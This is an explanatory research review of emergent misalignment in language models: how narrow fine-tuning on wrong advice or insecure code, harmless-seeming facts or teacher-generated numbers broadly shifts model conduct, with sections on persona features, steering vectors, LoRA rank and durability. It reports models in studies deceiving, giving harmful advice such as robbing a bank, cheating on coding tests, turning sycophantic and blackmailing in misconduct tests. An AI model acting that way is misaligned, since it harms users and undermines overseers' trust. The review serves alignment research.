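Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting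 a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly.

They then mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment was already detectable with 25% incorrect answers in health, but took 75% in code, where it was still mild. Together with Ouyang and colleagues' results for finance and code, this suggests that the safe percentage of incorrect answers depends on the subject.

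### How common the effect is

Published estimates of how often narrow training has this effect differ widely. The table compares the main experiments on open models.

| Experiment | Training data | Size of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | 4 to 671 billion parameters | Consistent effect in 2 of 12 models |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Reckless medical advice | The same 12 models | Effect in all 12 |
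| Turner and colleagues | Narrow bad advice | From 0.5 billion | 40% misaligned answers in a model with 14 billion |
| Domingues and colleagues | 13 datasets | 4 to 70 billion | Clear average shift in 7 of 8 models |

Training on insecure code had a consistent effect on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed an effect with only one of the two seeds. Dickson (2025) reports even weaker effects in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises that study as finding fewer than 1% of answers misaligned, though this was about ten times the rate before training. For rare behaviour, a tenfold increase is a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds, so the result can look negligible in percentage points but substantial in log-odds.

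In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect in small models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. That misalignment rate is much higher than GPT-4o's, though the model is far smaller.

The training data explain much of this disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Both results come from the same model, so its size can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also found more misalignment from bad advice than from code. They attribute this partly to how they produced the data, and partly to the fact that the model trained on code often answered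 ordinary questions with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned.

Bad medical advice is also closer in subject to Schreiber and Goldstein's test prompts, which are about harm, human safety and responsibility. A model that has learned to endanger patients may do badly on them without having changed much in other areas. Domingues and colleagues reduced this problem by removing test items on the same subject as the training data. They still found shifts in seven of their eight models, so overlap in subject can't explain the whole effect.

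Whether an experiment detects a change also depends on its criterion. Schreiber and Goldstein require statistical significance in both seeds, which can miss a moderate shift in a noisy model, whereas Turner and colleagues report the share of answers below a fixed score. Some experiments use an educational control, in which the insecure code has a legitimate teaching purpose, but Dickson found that models trained this way were themselves significantly more misaligned than the original models.

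It is unclear how model size affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation between the two was stronger for medical advice (0.90) than for code. But training on code had a consistent effect on only two of their open models, and they acknowledge that the largest models may account for the result. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among their eight models. The versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters worsened by 0.217 and 0.220, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible worsening, and Qwen3 worsened slightly less with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

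The training settings may also confound the comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for the same number of steps but chose a learning rate for each. If the larger models learned the narrow task more completely, that could partly explain their greater misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B, the only model in which Domingues and colleagues found no measurable shift, may have received a weaker intervention than the others because its design let LoRA change the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers.

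### One run from start to finish

Schreiber and Goldstein's training run with DeepSeek-V3.1 shows when the wider change appears. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had gained, and compared its general alignment score with that of a copy trained on secure code.

By step 8 of 40, after 1,024 examples, the model had gained 93% of the skill, and its alignment score was still close to the control's. The score then fell sharply, although the model had little left to learn, and ended 3.1 points below the control on the ten-point scale. With another seed, the model had learned the whole task by step 8, and its final score was 4.4 points below the control.

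A developer who stopped at step 8 would therefore have kept nearly all of the skill without a detectable general effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the task at a checkpoint with no detectable general effect. In the other two, avoiding the effect meant stopping with 75% or 87% of the task learned. The last checkpoint without a significant effect ranged from step 8 to step 36, and in Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

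Early stopping may also leave a tendency that an ordinary test doesn't detect. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged malicious behaviour. The early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time when told to be evil, much closer to the secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B model gave them 43% to 48% of the time under several hostile prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek but left much of it in Qwen, where hostile prompts could elicit it.

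Early stopping failed for medical advice. On average, the general effect appeared after only 39% of the total drop in training loss, and no model reached 90% of the drop without it. The last safe checkpoint was at step 4 or earlier in 11 of the 12 models, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. If these runs used the same batch size as the code runs, about 500 examples were enough to end the safe period.

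The pattern was different for truthfulness. Most of the medical models that became less truthful on questions about common misconceptions did so late enough for early stopping to help. But in one code run, Llama 3.1 70B started becoming less truthful before it had made any measurable progress on the task. A developer who monitored only one kind of misconduct could miss such a change.

A developer without access to checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment when Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better.

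### The search for a better schedule

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could let a model learn a narrow task without changing its general conduct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some reset it to a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. A reset might move the model from one solution to another that fits the training data equally well but affects its general conduct less.

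To find such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment advantage in these pairs shrank as they tested on more questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Misalignment generally rose as training loss fell, whatever the schedule. The search covered only one model, one dataset and two families of schedule, so a solution may exist with other models, data or schedules.

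This result seems to contradict the success of early stopping, but the two experiments measure learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein measure how insecure the model's code is, which hardly changes once nearly all of the code is insecure. Training loss can keep falling after that, because the model becomes more certain of answers it already gives. The data also differ. Financial advice is more like medical advice than like code, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate the task from the general effect in medicine either.

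Log-odds make the first point clearer. Suppose a model initially writes insecure code 5% of the time (−3 in log-odds) and misbehaves on unrelated questions 0.01% of the time (−9). Suppose also that nine tenths of every increase on coding requests carries over to the unrelated questions. These figures are invented, but they produce a pattern like DeepSeek's:

| Point in training | Insecure code | Misconduct on unrelated questions |
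|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.01% |
| Task apparently learned | 95% | 3% |
| Further training | 99.8% | 29% |

The change spreads at a constant rate, but it seems to appear only after the model has learned the task. If the unrelated questions started at −5 instead of −9, the misconduct rate would already be 60% when the task was 95% learned. That resembles the medical runs, where the tests were closer to the training data. The calculation doesn't fully explain the DeepSeek result, because learning should slow down as less error remains, but DeepSeek's alignment score fell quickly after step 8.

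### Why a general change can be easier

One explanation is that a general bad character is an easier solution for training to find than a rule limited to one subject. Consider a simplified model in which two adjustable values raise the score of an insecure answer. The value g represents a general tendency to harm the user, and n represents a tendency to write insecure code only. The score on a coding request is

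z = ag + bn

where a and b are the model's sensitivity to each value. A training step with learning rate η and remaining error e increases g by ηea and n by ηeb. The resulting contributions to z are ηea² and ηeb². If the model is three times as sensitive to the general tendency, that tendency does nine times as much of the work. On a question about family life, n has no effect but g still does.

Nothing in the training data discourages a general change in conduct, because all the examples are about code. A narrow rule and a general tendency fit the examples equally well, so the model learns whichever is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) showing that the general solution is also more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. None of the schedules tried in the paper led to a narrow solution, which is consistent with this finding.

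This explanation accounts for the spread but does little to explain its form. It doesn't predict whether a model trained on insecure code will seek power, insult people or give bad medical advice. It also leaves open why the model is so sensitive to a general tendency.

### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues looked for that reason inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They trained one with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text, so that its features would represent concepts formed before the model became an assistant.

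The researchers measured the average strength of each feature on prompts from the misalignment test, before and after training on bad answers, and selected 1,000 features that had become stronger. They then steered the model with each one and studied ten further. Adding these ten features to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the altered models reduced misalignment.

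The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Among the models the researchers compared, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest.

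The feature was also already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Its activity also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. Monitoring such features could therefore warn a developer of changes that a small set of questions doesn't reveal.

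The results from Wang and colleagues are good evidence for the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training favours whichever character would have written the examples. Steering with the feature can cause or suppress misalignment, so the link between them is more than a correlation. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with RL that rewarded bad advice. A reward score carries very little information, so the model probably already represented the character that the score strengthened.

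GPT-4o models that had never received safety training also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad answers, about as strongly as models that had, so the effect can't be only a loss of safety training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, emergent misalignment still occurred with all four pretraining mixtures that Tice and colleagues tested, including the one that produced the best behaviour beforehand. Pretraining on texts about well-behaved AIs may make a bad character less likely at first, but it didn't stop narrow training from bringing one out.

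The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misconduct in any of the fine-tuned models. The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment in a particular test, so other features may matter for conduct that the test doesn't cover.

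*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. It also reports that the misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. For example, the length of the training answers largely explained an apparently rapid recovery in its experiments. A feature that identifies misaligned models perfectly in one set of experiments therefore needs testing on models trained on other datasets and by other laboratories.

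### Overlap between prompts

A third explanation concerns how similarly the model represents the training and test prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared a model's activations on both kinds of prompt before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the activations in similar directions on both, even though the test prompts were unrelated to the training subject. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar the changes were. This relationship nearly disappeared in a control that replaced the training prompts with random directions.

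This resembles the similarity term in Ren and Sutherland's equation, which governs how much a training step on one prompt affects another. It may help explain why the same model gives alarming answers to a question about ruling the world and sensible ones to a question about boredom. The model's activations before fine-tuning also predicted about 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions after fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test most carefully.

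Overlap can't explain which way the model's conduct changes, because good answers to the same prompts would presumably spread through the same overlap. The evidence is also correlational, covers one layer at a time and comes only from LoRA training. A stronger test would change the overlap, for instance by rewriting the training prompts, and check whether the spread changes too.

The three explanations are compatible. A character formed in pretraining could be the easy general solution, and overlap could determine which questions bring it out. Developers can't yet use any of them to predict how far a given dataset will shift a given model, so they still have to measure the shift.

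### Desirable values that bring others with them

Harmless training also affects behaviour it did not target. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models to express 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and creativity. They took four existing preference datasets and had a language model list the values expressed in each answer. For each target value, they kept the pairs where only one answer expressed it, and used DPO to train the models to prefer that answer. The number of pairs ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

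When Arora and colleagues trained models on one value, the models often expressed related values too. Models trained on creativity also expressed innovation, models trained on honesty expressed transparency, and models trained on justice expressed fairness. All the value-trained models used more empathetic and validating language, which the researchers describe as making them more sycophantic. Models trained on humour claimed more often to have a physical body.

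Refusals of harmful requests rose after training on empathy, honesty and legality, although not all of those examples came from safety data. Refusals fell after training on violence and deception, and fell further after training on creativity. A developer training a writing assistant to be more imaginative could therefore weaken its safeguards without using any harmful examples.

However, these side effects may not come mainly from the training. The tests of validating language and refusals combined training with a system prompt that told the model to express the value. For models that were already assistants, the prompt had much more influence than the training did:

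| Model | Original | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The figures show how often a model's answers to prompts about political issues expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. For OLMo 2 Instruct, the prompt shifted the log-odds by about 3.7 and the training by about 0.4. The prompt had little effect on the base models until they had also been trained.

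The experiment also needs another control, trained on randomly selected pairs from the same datasets. Every value-trained model became more validating, so the cause could be something that all the preference data share. Validating language is only one part of sycophancy, which also includes giving up a correct answer to please a user. The Llama and Mistral Instruct models improved on average on TruthfulQA after value training, so becoming more validating did not make them more prone to common misconceptions.

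The number of training examples was a poor predictor of how often a model expressed the value it was trained on. At the standard training setting, models trained on 3,590 pairs about justice expressed it in 50% of answers, while models trained on 15,758 pairs about curiosity expressed it in only 14%. The test helps explain this, because an essay on a political issue offers more occasions to discuss justice than to show curiosity. Training also penalised models for moving away from the starting model, and weakening this penalty from its strictest setting to its loosest raised the expression of creativity from 10% to 51% with the same data.

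### Characters implied by harmless facts

Training data can also imply a character without expressing any values. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They also trained a model on harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, none of which identified him on its own. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

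The Bayesian picture of training describes this well. A taste for a particular composer barely distinguishes one person from another, but the evidence from dozens of such details adds up. If each of 50 independent details were only 1.3 times as likely to come from one character as from another, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the first character by about 500,000, yet a filter that inspects examples one at a time would find nothing to remove.

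Ordinary answers written by people can cause a weaker version of this effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the best-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the worst-rated. Wang and colleagues, however, trained GPT-4o on several human-written datasets and found less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. The two studies used different models, datasets and judges, so it's unclear whether correct human answers generally carry this risk.

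### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data contained no reference to them. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally required both models to start from the same base model.

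A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how a small change in each weight affects those outputs. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is

ηJᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The overlap between this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. Since the teacher's preference for owls is part of Δ, the student may acquire some of it. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so the same step has no particular reason to produce the trait.

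The calculation covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that any given trait will transfer. But it shows a different cause of spread from the implied characters in the bird and biography experiments, where a reader could in principle recognise the character from the content of the examples. In subliminal learning, the trait's transfer depends on a relationship between two sets of weights, so rewriting the same content with an unrelated model should prevent the transfer. Researchers also have to consider this when interpreting the effects of training on machine-written text, which is why *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* included answers written by people.

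### One phenomenon or several

These causes may produce different kinds of misconduct, which a single misalignment score would combine. Domingues and colleagues tested this by measuring eight behaviours in each of 104 combinations of model and dataset. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. This suggests that the behaviours share a common component, but it could also reflect differences in how much each model changed overall. Ministral-3-14B shifted on every behaviour and Qwen3.8-27B on almost none, which would create a correlation even if the behaviours had separate causes.

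Results on the eight questions left about 40% of the variation in the detailed results unexplained. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on bad mathematics also gave a rate of zero but shifted deception by 0.31. Models trained on incorrect financial advice scored slightly worse on the eight questions than models trained on sycophantic answers, although the sycophantic data caused more than twice as large a shift across the eight behaviours.

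Deception increased in every model and showed the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets. In Gemma-4-31B, it shifted by 0.425, while the average shift was 0.079. These numbers can be misleading because deception was already common before training, at rates between 46% and 70%. From a rate of 60%, a shift of 0.425 on this scale is a rise to 77%, or only 0.8 in log-odds.

Wang and colleagues found similar differences in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Obvious errors in the training data led to more satirical and illegal suggestions than subtle errors did.

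The evidence fits several related effects better than a single shift from good to bad conduct. Most of the 104 combinations in Domingues and colleagues' study had low or moderate overall rates, where two models with the same score could differ greatly. Models with high overall rates behaved more alike, perhaps because some of their scores had little room left to rise. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose needs to test separately for deception, discrimination and harmful advice, because a good result on one test is weak evidence about the others.

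## How small the change inside the model can be

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour in many situations while changing very little of the model. The amount of change in the model is separate from the amount of training data, since a long training run may adjust only a handful of numbers and a single example can slightly shift billions of weights.

### Counting the trained numbers

A rank-r LoRA update to a d × k weight matrix has r(d + k) trainable parameters, compared with dk for the full matrix (*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, 2026). For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, a rank-1 update has 10,240 parameters, or about 20 KB at 16 bits each, while the full matrix has 26.2 million, or about 52 MB.

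Developers usually apply LoRA to several matrices in every layer, so the total number of trained parameters is larger than for a single matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of about 3 million parameters for Llama 3 8B, at rank 1. That is about 6 MB, or 0.04% of the model.

A rank-1 addition changes a matrix's output from Wx to

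Wx + b(a·x)

where a and b are the two trained vectors. It always pushes the output along b, and how hard it pushes depends on how well the input x matches a. A steering vector gives every input the same push, so a rank-1 addition works much like a steering vector that switches on for certain inputs.

### Rank-1 training and broad misalignment

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original study of emergent misalignment. They varied the rank of the LoRA addition and asked each model that study's eight questions, collecting 800 answers.

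| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

The smallest addition, rank 1, had the largest general effect, 2.2 higher in log-odds than rank 64. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a low-rank addition is too small to learn a solution specific to insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general bad character that the model already represents.

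The pattern may be specific to this model. In the 7B and 14B versions, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The data also matter. Training all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so developers can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep a change narrow.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the distance the weights move explains the result. They trained all the weights on insecure code but penalised movement away from the starting values. The strongest penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, yet misalignment never rose above about 1.1%. Limiting how far the weights moved therefore did not have the same effect as restricting the rank of the change, although they ran this test with only one seed.

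### Adding a single direction

To find a steering vector for a trait, researchers usually have a model answer questions under prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that call for its opposite. They then subtract the average activations:

v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

Anthropic's persona vectors are of this type. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure for finding them can start from just a plain-language description of the trait. If a model's activations are 5,120 numbers long, the vector takes up about 10 KB.

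If the log-odds of a behaviour depend linearly on the activations h, as w·h + c, then adding αv to h changes the log-odds by α(w·v) for every prompt. This is the steering term in the equation Bigelow and colleagues fitted to models' answers about themselves. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes this linearity only for small changes to the activations.

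Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, measured the effect of single vectors on sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion, and compared the probability of an answer that agreed with the user to that of one that didn't. One vector came from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Others were vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had already computed without any data on sycophancy.

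The role vectors achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The comparison with random vectors implies that the role vectors lowered the log-odds of agreeing by about 0.5 to 0.7 in Gemma and 1.7 to 2.3 in Qwen. But random vectors of the same strength lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.76 in Qwen, so between a third and a half of the role vectors' effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

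The change in Gemma's answers is also hard to interpret. The Skeptic vector lowered its rate of agreement with the user from about 60% to 50%. But each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. Gemma already picked the first option 93% of the time. It may have become less responsive to the user's opinion without getting better at judging the question. On 16 factual claims, Qwen still gave the right answer every time under the Skeptic and Judge vectors.

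The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the purpose-built vector, so sycophancy doesn't depend on a single direction. However, steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy, so a role's name is a poor predictor of its vector's effect.

Adding or removing a single direction can also cause or reduce broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction for the bad character from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, a shift of 0.9 in log-odds. Removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not have this effect, so the relevant direction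 depends partly on the training data.

Subtracting a trait's direction from a model's activations can suppress the trait while the model is in use but strengthen it if done during training. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the bad character's direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on bad medical advice. The finished model was misaligned about 50% of the time, compared with 24% without the subtraction, and the increase appeared with all three seeds. They think the training compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the character in the weights. By the same logic, Anthropic's method for preventing an unwanted trait adds the trait's vector during training so that the weights change less.

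### Where coherence breaks down

A stronger steering vector strengthens a trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including sycophancy, at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. Scores for misaligned traits peaked lower and declined sooner than those for personas such as pirates.

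Simple geometry can account for much of this. Models usually rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so a large added vector crowds out what was there before. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activations and s times as long, the cosine between the old and new activations is

1/√(1+s²)

At s = 0.25 the cosine is 0.97, so the activations still represent the user's question almost as before. The cosine falls to 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3. As s increases, relevance therefore falls from the start, while the trait strengthens until the activations retain too little of the question for the model to answer it.

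The strength α means little without knowing the size of the model's activations. Kelkar and colleagues used a strength of 2,000 for the critical roles in Gemma but 200 in Qwen, which has smaller activations. At a strength of 500, the vector for a pacifist role made Qwen repeat one phrase in a loop.

Steering did about as well as prompting on traits but much worse on identities that require knowledge. In Bas and Novak's tests, misaligned traits scored 71.3 out of 100 with steering and 69.4 with a prompt. Imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, but the steering average probably includes steering strengths that no operator would choose.

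The trade-off also depends on where the vector is applied. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared five places in a model and got the best balance for a humorous persona by applying the vector to a selected group of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.

Steering doesn't require training the model, but it does take some data and testing. Bas and Novak used 200 examples per vector and found that vectors made from larger sets could be used at higher strengths. The distance between the two averages did not predict how well a vector would work, so an operator has to test several strengths.

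### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters than a normal LoRA addition contains. Their method combines directions already present in each weight matrix, using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that set the combination, and many matrices can share one list. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, RL raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%.

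The gain may be smaller than it looks, because a second table in the same paper, with a baseline from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on this test. The two baselines may reflect different prompts or scoring. If so, part of the improvement could come from presenting answers in the format the scoring requires. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

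With only 13 trained parameters, supervised fine-tuning did much worse than RL, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They attribute this to irrelevant detail in the demonstrations the model learns from. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models.

Although these 26 bytes are a very small change to the model, producing them took a substantial amount of training. The model made three passes over 7,500 problems and wrote four answers to each problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 scored answers. The researchers also tried several learning rates.

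### The superficial alignment hypothesis in bits

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters have cited small datasets, small changes to the weights and well-chosen prompts as evidence, but these arguments had no common unit of measurement.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* provides one by measuring the length of a program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it defines

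C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The model and standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length. No method can compute the minimum length, so any working program gives only an upper limit on it.

The researchers built such programs in three ways. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain LoRA weights, and others contain compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering. The model itself does the compression. A token it gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model already predicts well needs little space.

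Without help, none of the pretrained models answered more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly. With a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), Olmo 3 32B answered 72.2% correctly, and with one of about 1.2 million bits (151 KB), it answered 78.4%. The smaller program therefore raised the log-odds of a correct answer by at least 1.8, and the larger one, about 275 times as long, added only 0.3 more.

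These amounts are measured after compression, so they look smaller than they would to someone preparing a dataset. At 2 bits per token, 151 KB (1.2 million bits) would hold about 600,000 tokens of examples, not much less than LIMA's 750,000. So 151 KB and a thousand good examples may contain similar amounts of information.

Post-training shortens the programs further. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. Post-training included training data for this test, so direct practice may explain part of the difference.

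### What a short program proves

A short program shows that the pretrained model could nearly do the task already, but the program may still be hard to find. The measure counts only the finished program, not the search that produced it. A list of 26 bytes can take 2²⁰⁸ values, too many to try one by one, and Morris and colleagues needed their 90,000 scored answers to find a good one.

A short program that scores well on average over a fixed range of inputs may still fail on others, as the automated researchers' remedy for prompt injection did on related benchmarks. Its effect may also be temporary, since a prompt is among the shortest programs.

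The researchers measured only skills, but their definition could also apply to a disposition, with the rate of good conduct as the score. If the prohibitions that lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate took 100 tokens, at 4 bits each, they would form a program of 400 bits, or 50 bytes, that shifted the log-odds by 3.7.

But the standard for a disposition is often much higher than for a task. A score of 78% is strong on maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well in 78% of the misconduct tests before anyone tried to correct its behaviour, but developers want rates above 99%, in situations they can't list in advance. The maths results suggest that the last few points can require far more information than the first large gain, but they don't show how much more conduct would require.

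### Surface style and the rest of alignment

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tests a different meaning of "superficial". The researchers trained Llama 2 base models to imitate the matching chat models, but changed only the output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token. The earlier layers processed text as before.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful responses | Correct maths answers | Truthful, informative answers |
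|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| With new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new output layer also eliminated toxic responses, but averaged over two model sizes, it recovered only 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, the altered model set out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

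The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. Refusals depend mainly on those tokens, so the result is much weaker evidence about an agent that must notice, many steps into a task, that its plan would harm someone. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, also found that safety fine-tuning only minimally changed the weights they examined.

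A shallow change can still involve many weights. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million, roughly ten million times as many as Morris and colleagues trained. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* found that retraining the output layer of Olmo 3 7B was an inefficient way to adapt the model, because it produced neither short programs nor high scores. A model can therefore fail a test of shallowness and still need very little information to learn the task.

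### What this explains about small datasets

A small dataset can change a model's disposition when the data only has to select among behaviours the model already represents. In the earlier example of a character with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, reaching even odds takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of evidence. Eighty examples could supply that if each provided an eighth of a bit.

Some much larger datasets fail even though the change needed inside the model can be small. The plain temptation transcripts did little for Sonnet 4, while the much smaller set of ethical advice worked well. Since the same model could hold the better disposition, the transcripts can't have failed for lack of room in its weights. They must have done too little to steer training toward that disposition rather than a narrower habit.

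Program length could also help decide between the selection view and the elastic view. A rise in misconduct from 5% to 50% and a fall from 50% to 5% are equally large in log-odds. If the selection view is right, the shortest programs for the two shifts should be about the same length. The elastic view implies that the program should be longer for the shift away from the model's pretrained behaviour.

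## Whether a changed disposition survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves as they want, perhaps for coding or a new product, and customers may fine-tune it on data the developer never sees. Even if this later training has nothing to do with the disposition, it changes the same weights, so a shift that looked large when the developer measured it may have disappeared from the version people use.

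### The wash-out test

To test durability, researchers install a behaviour, train the model further on unrelated data, and measure the behaviour again. The share of the shift that the model has lost is

share lost = (rate after later training − rate after installation) / (starting rate − rate after installation)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 43% of scenarios at first and in 3% after alignment training. If training on ordinary instructions then raises the rate to 23%, the share of the shift lost is (23 − 3)/(43 − 3), or 50%. The share is 0% if the whole shift survives and 100% if the model returns to its original rate.

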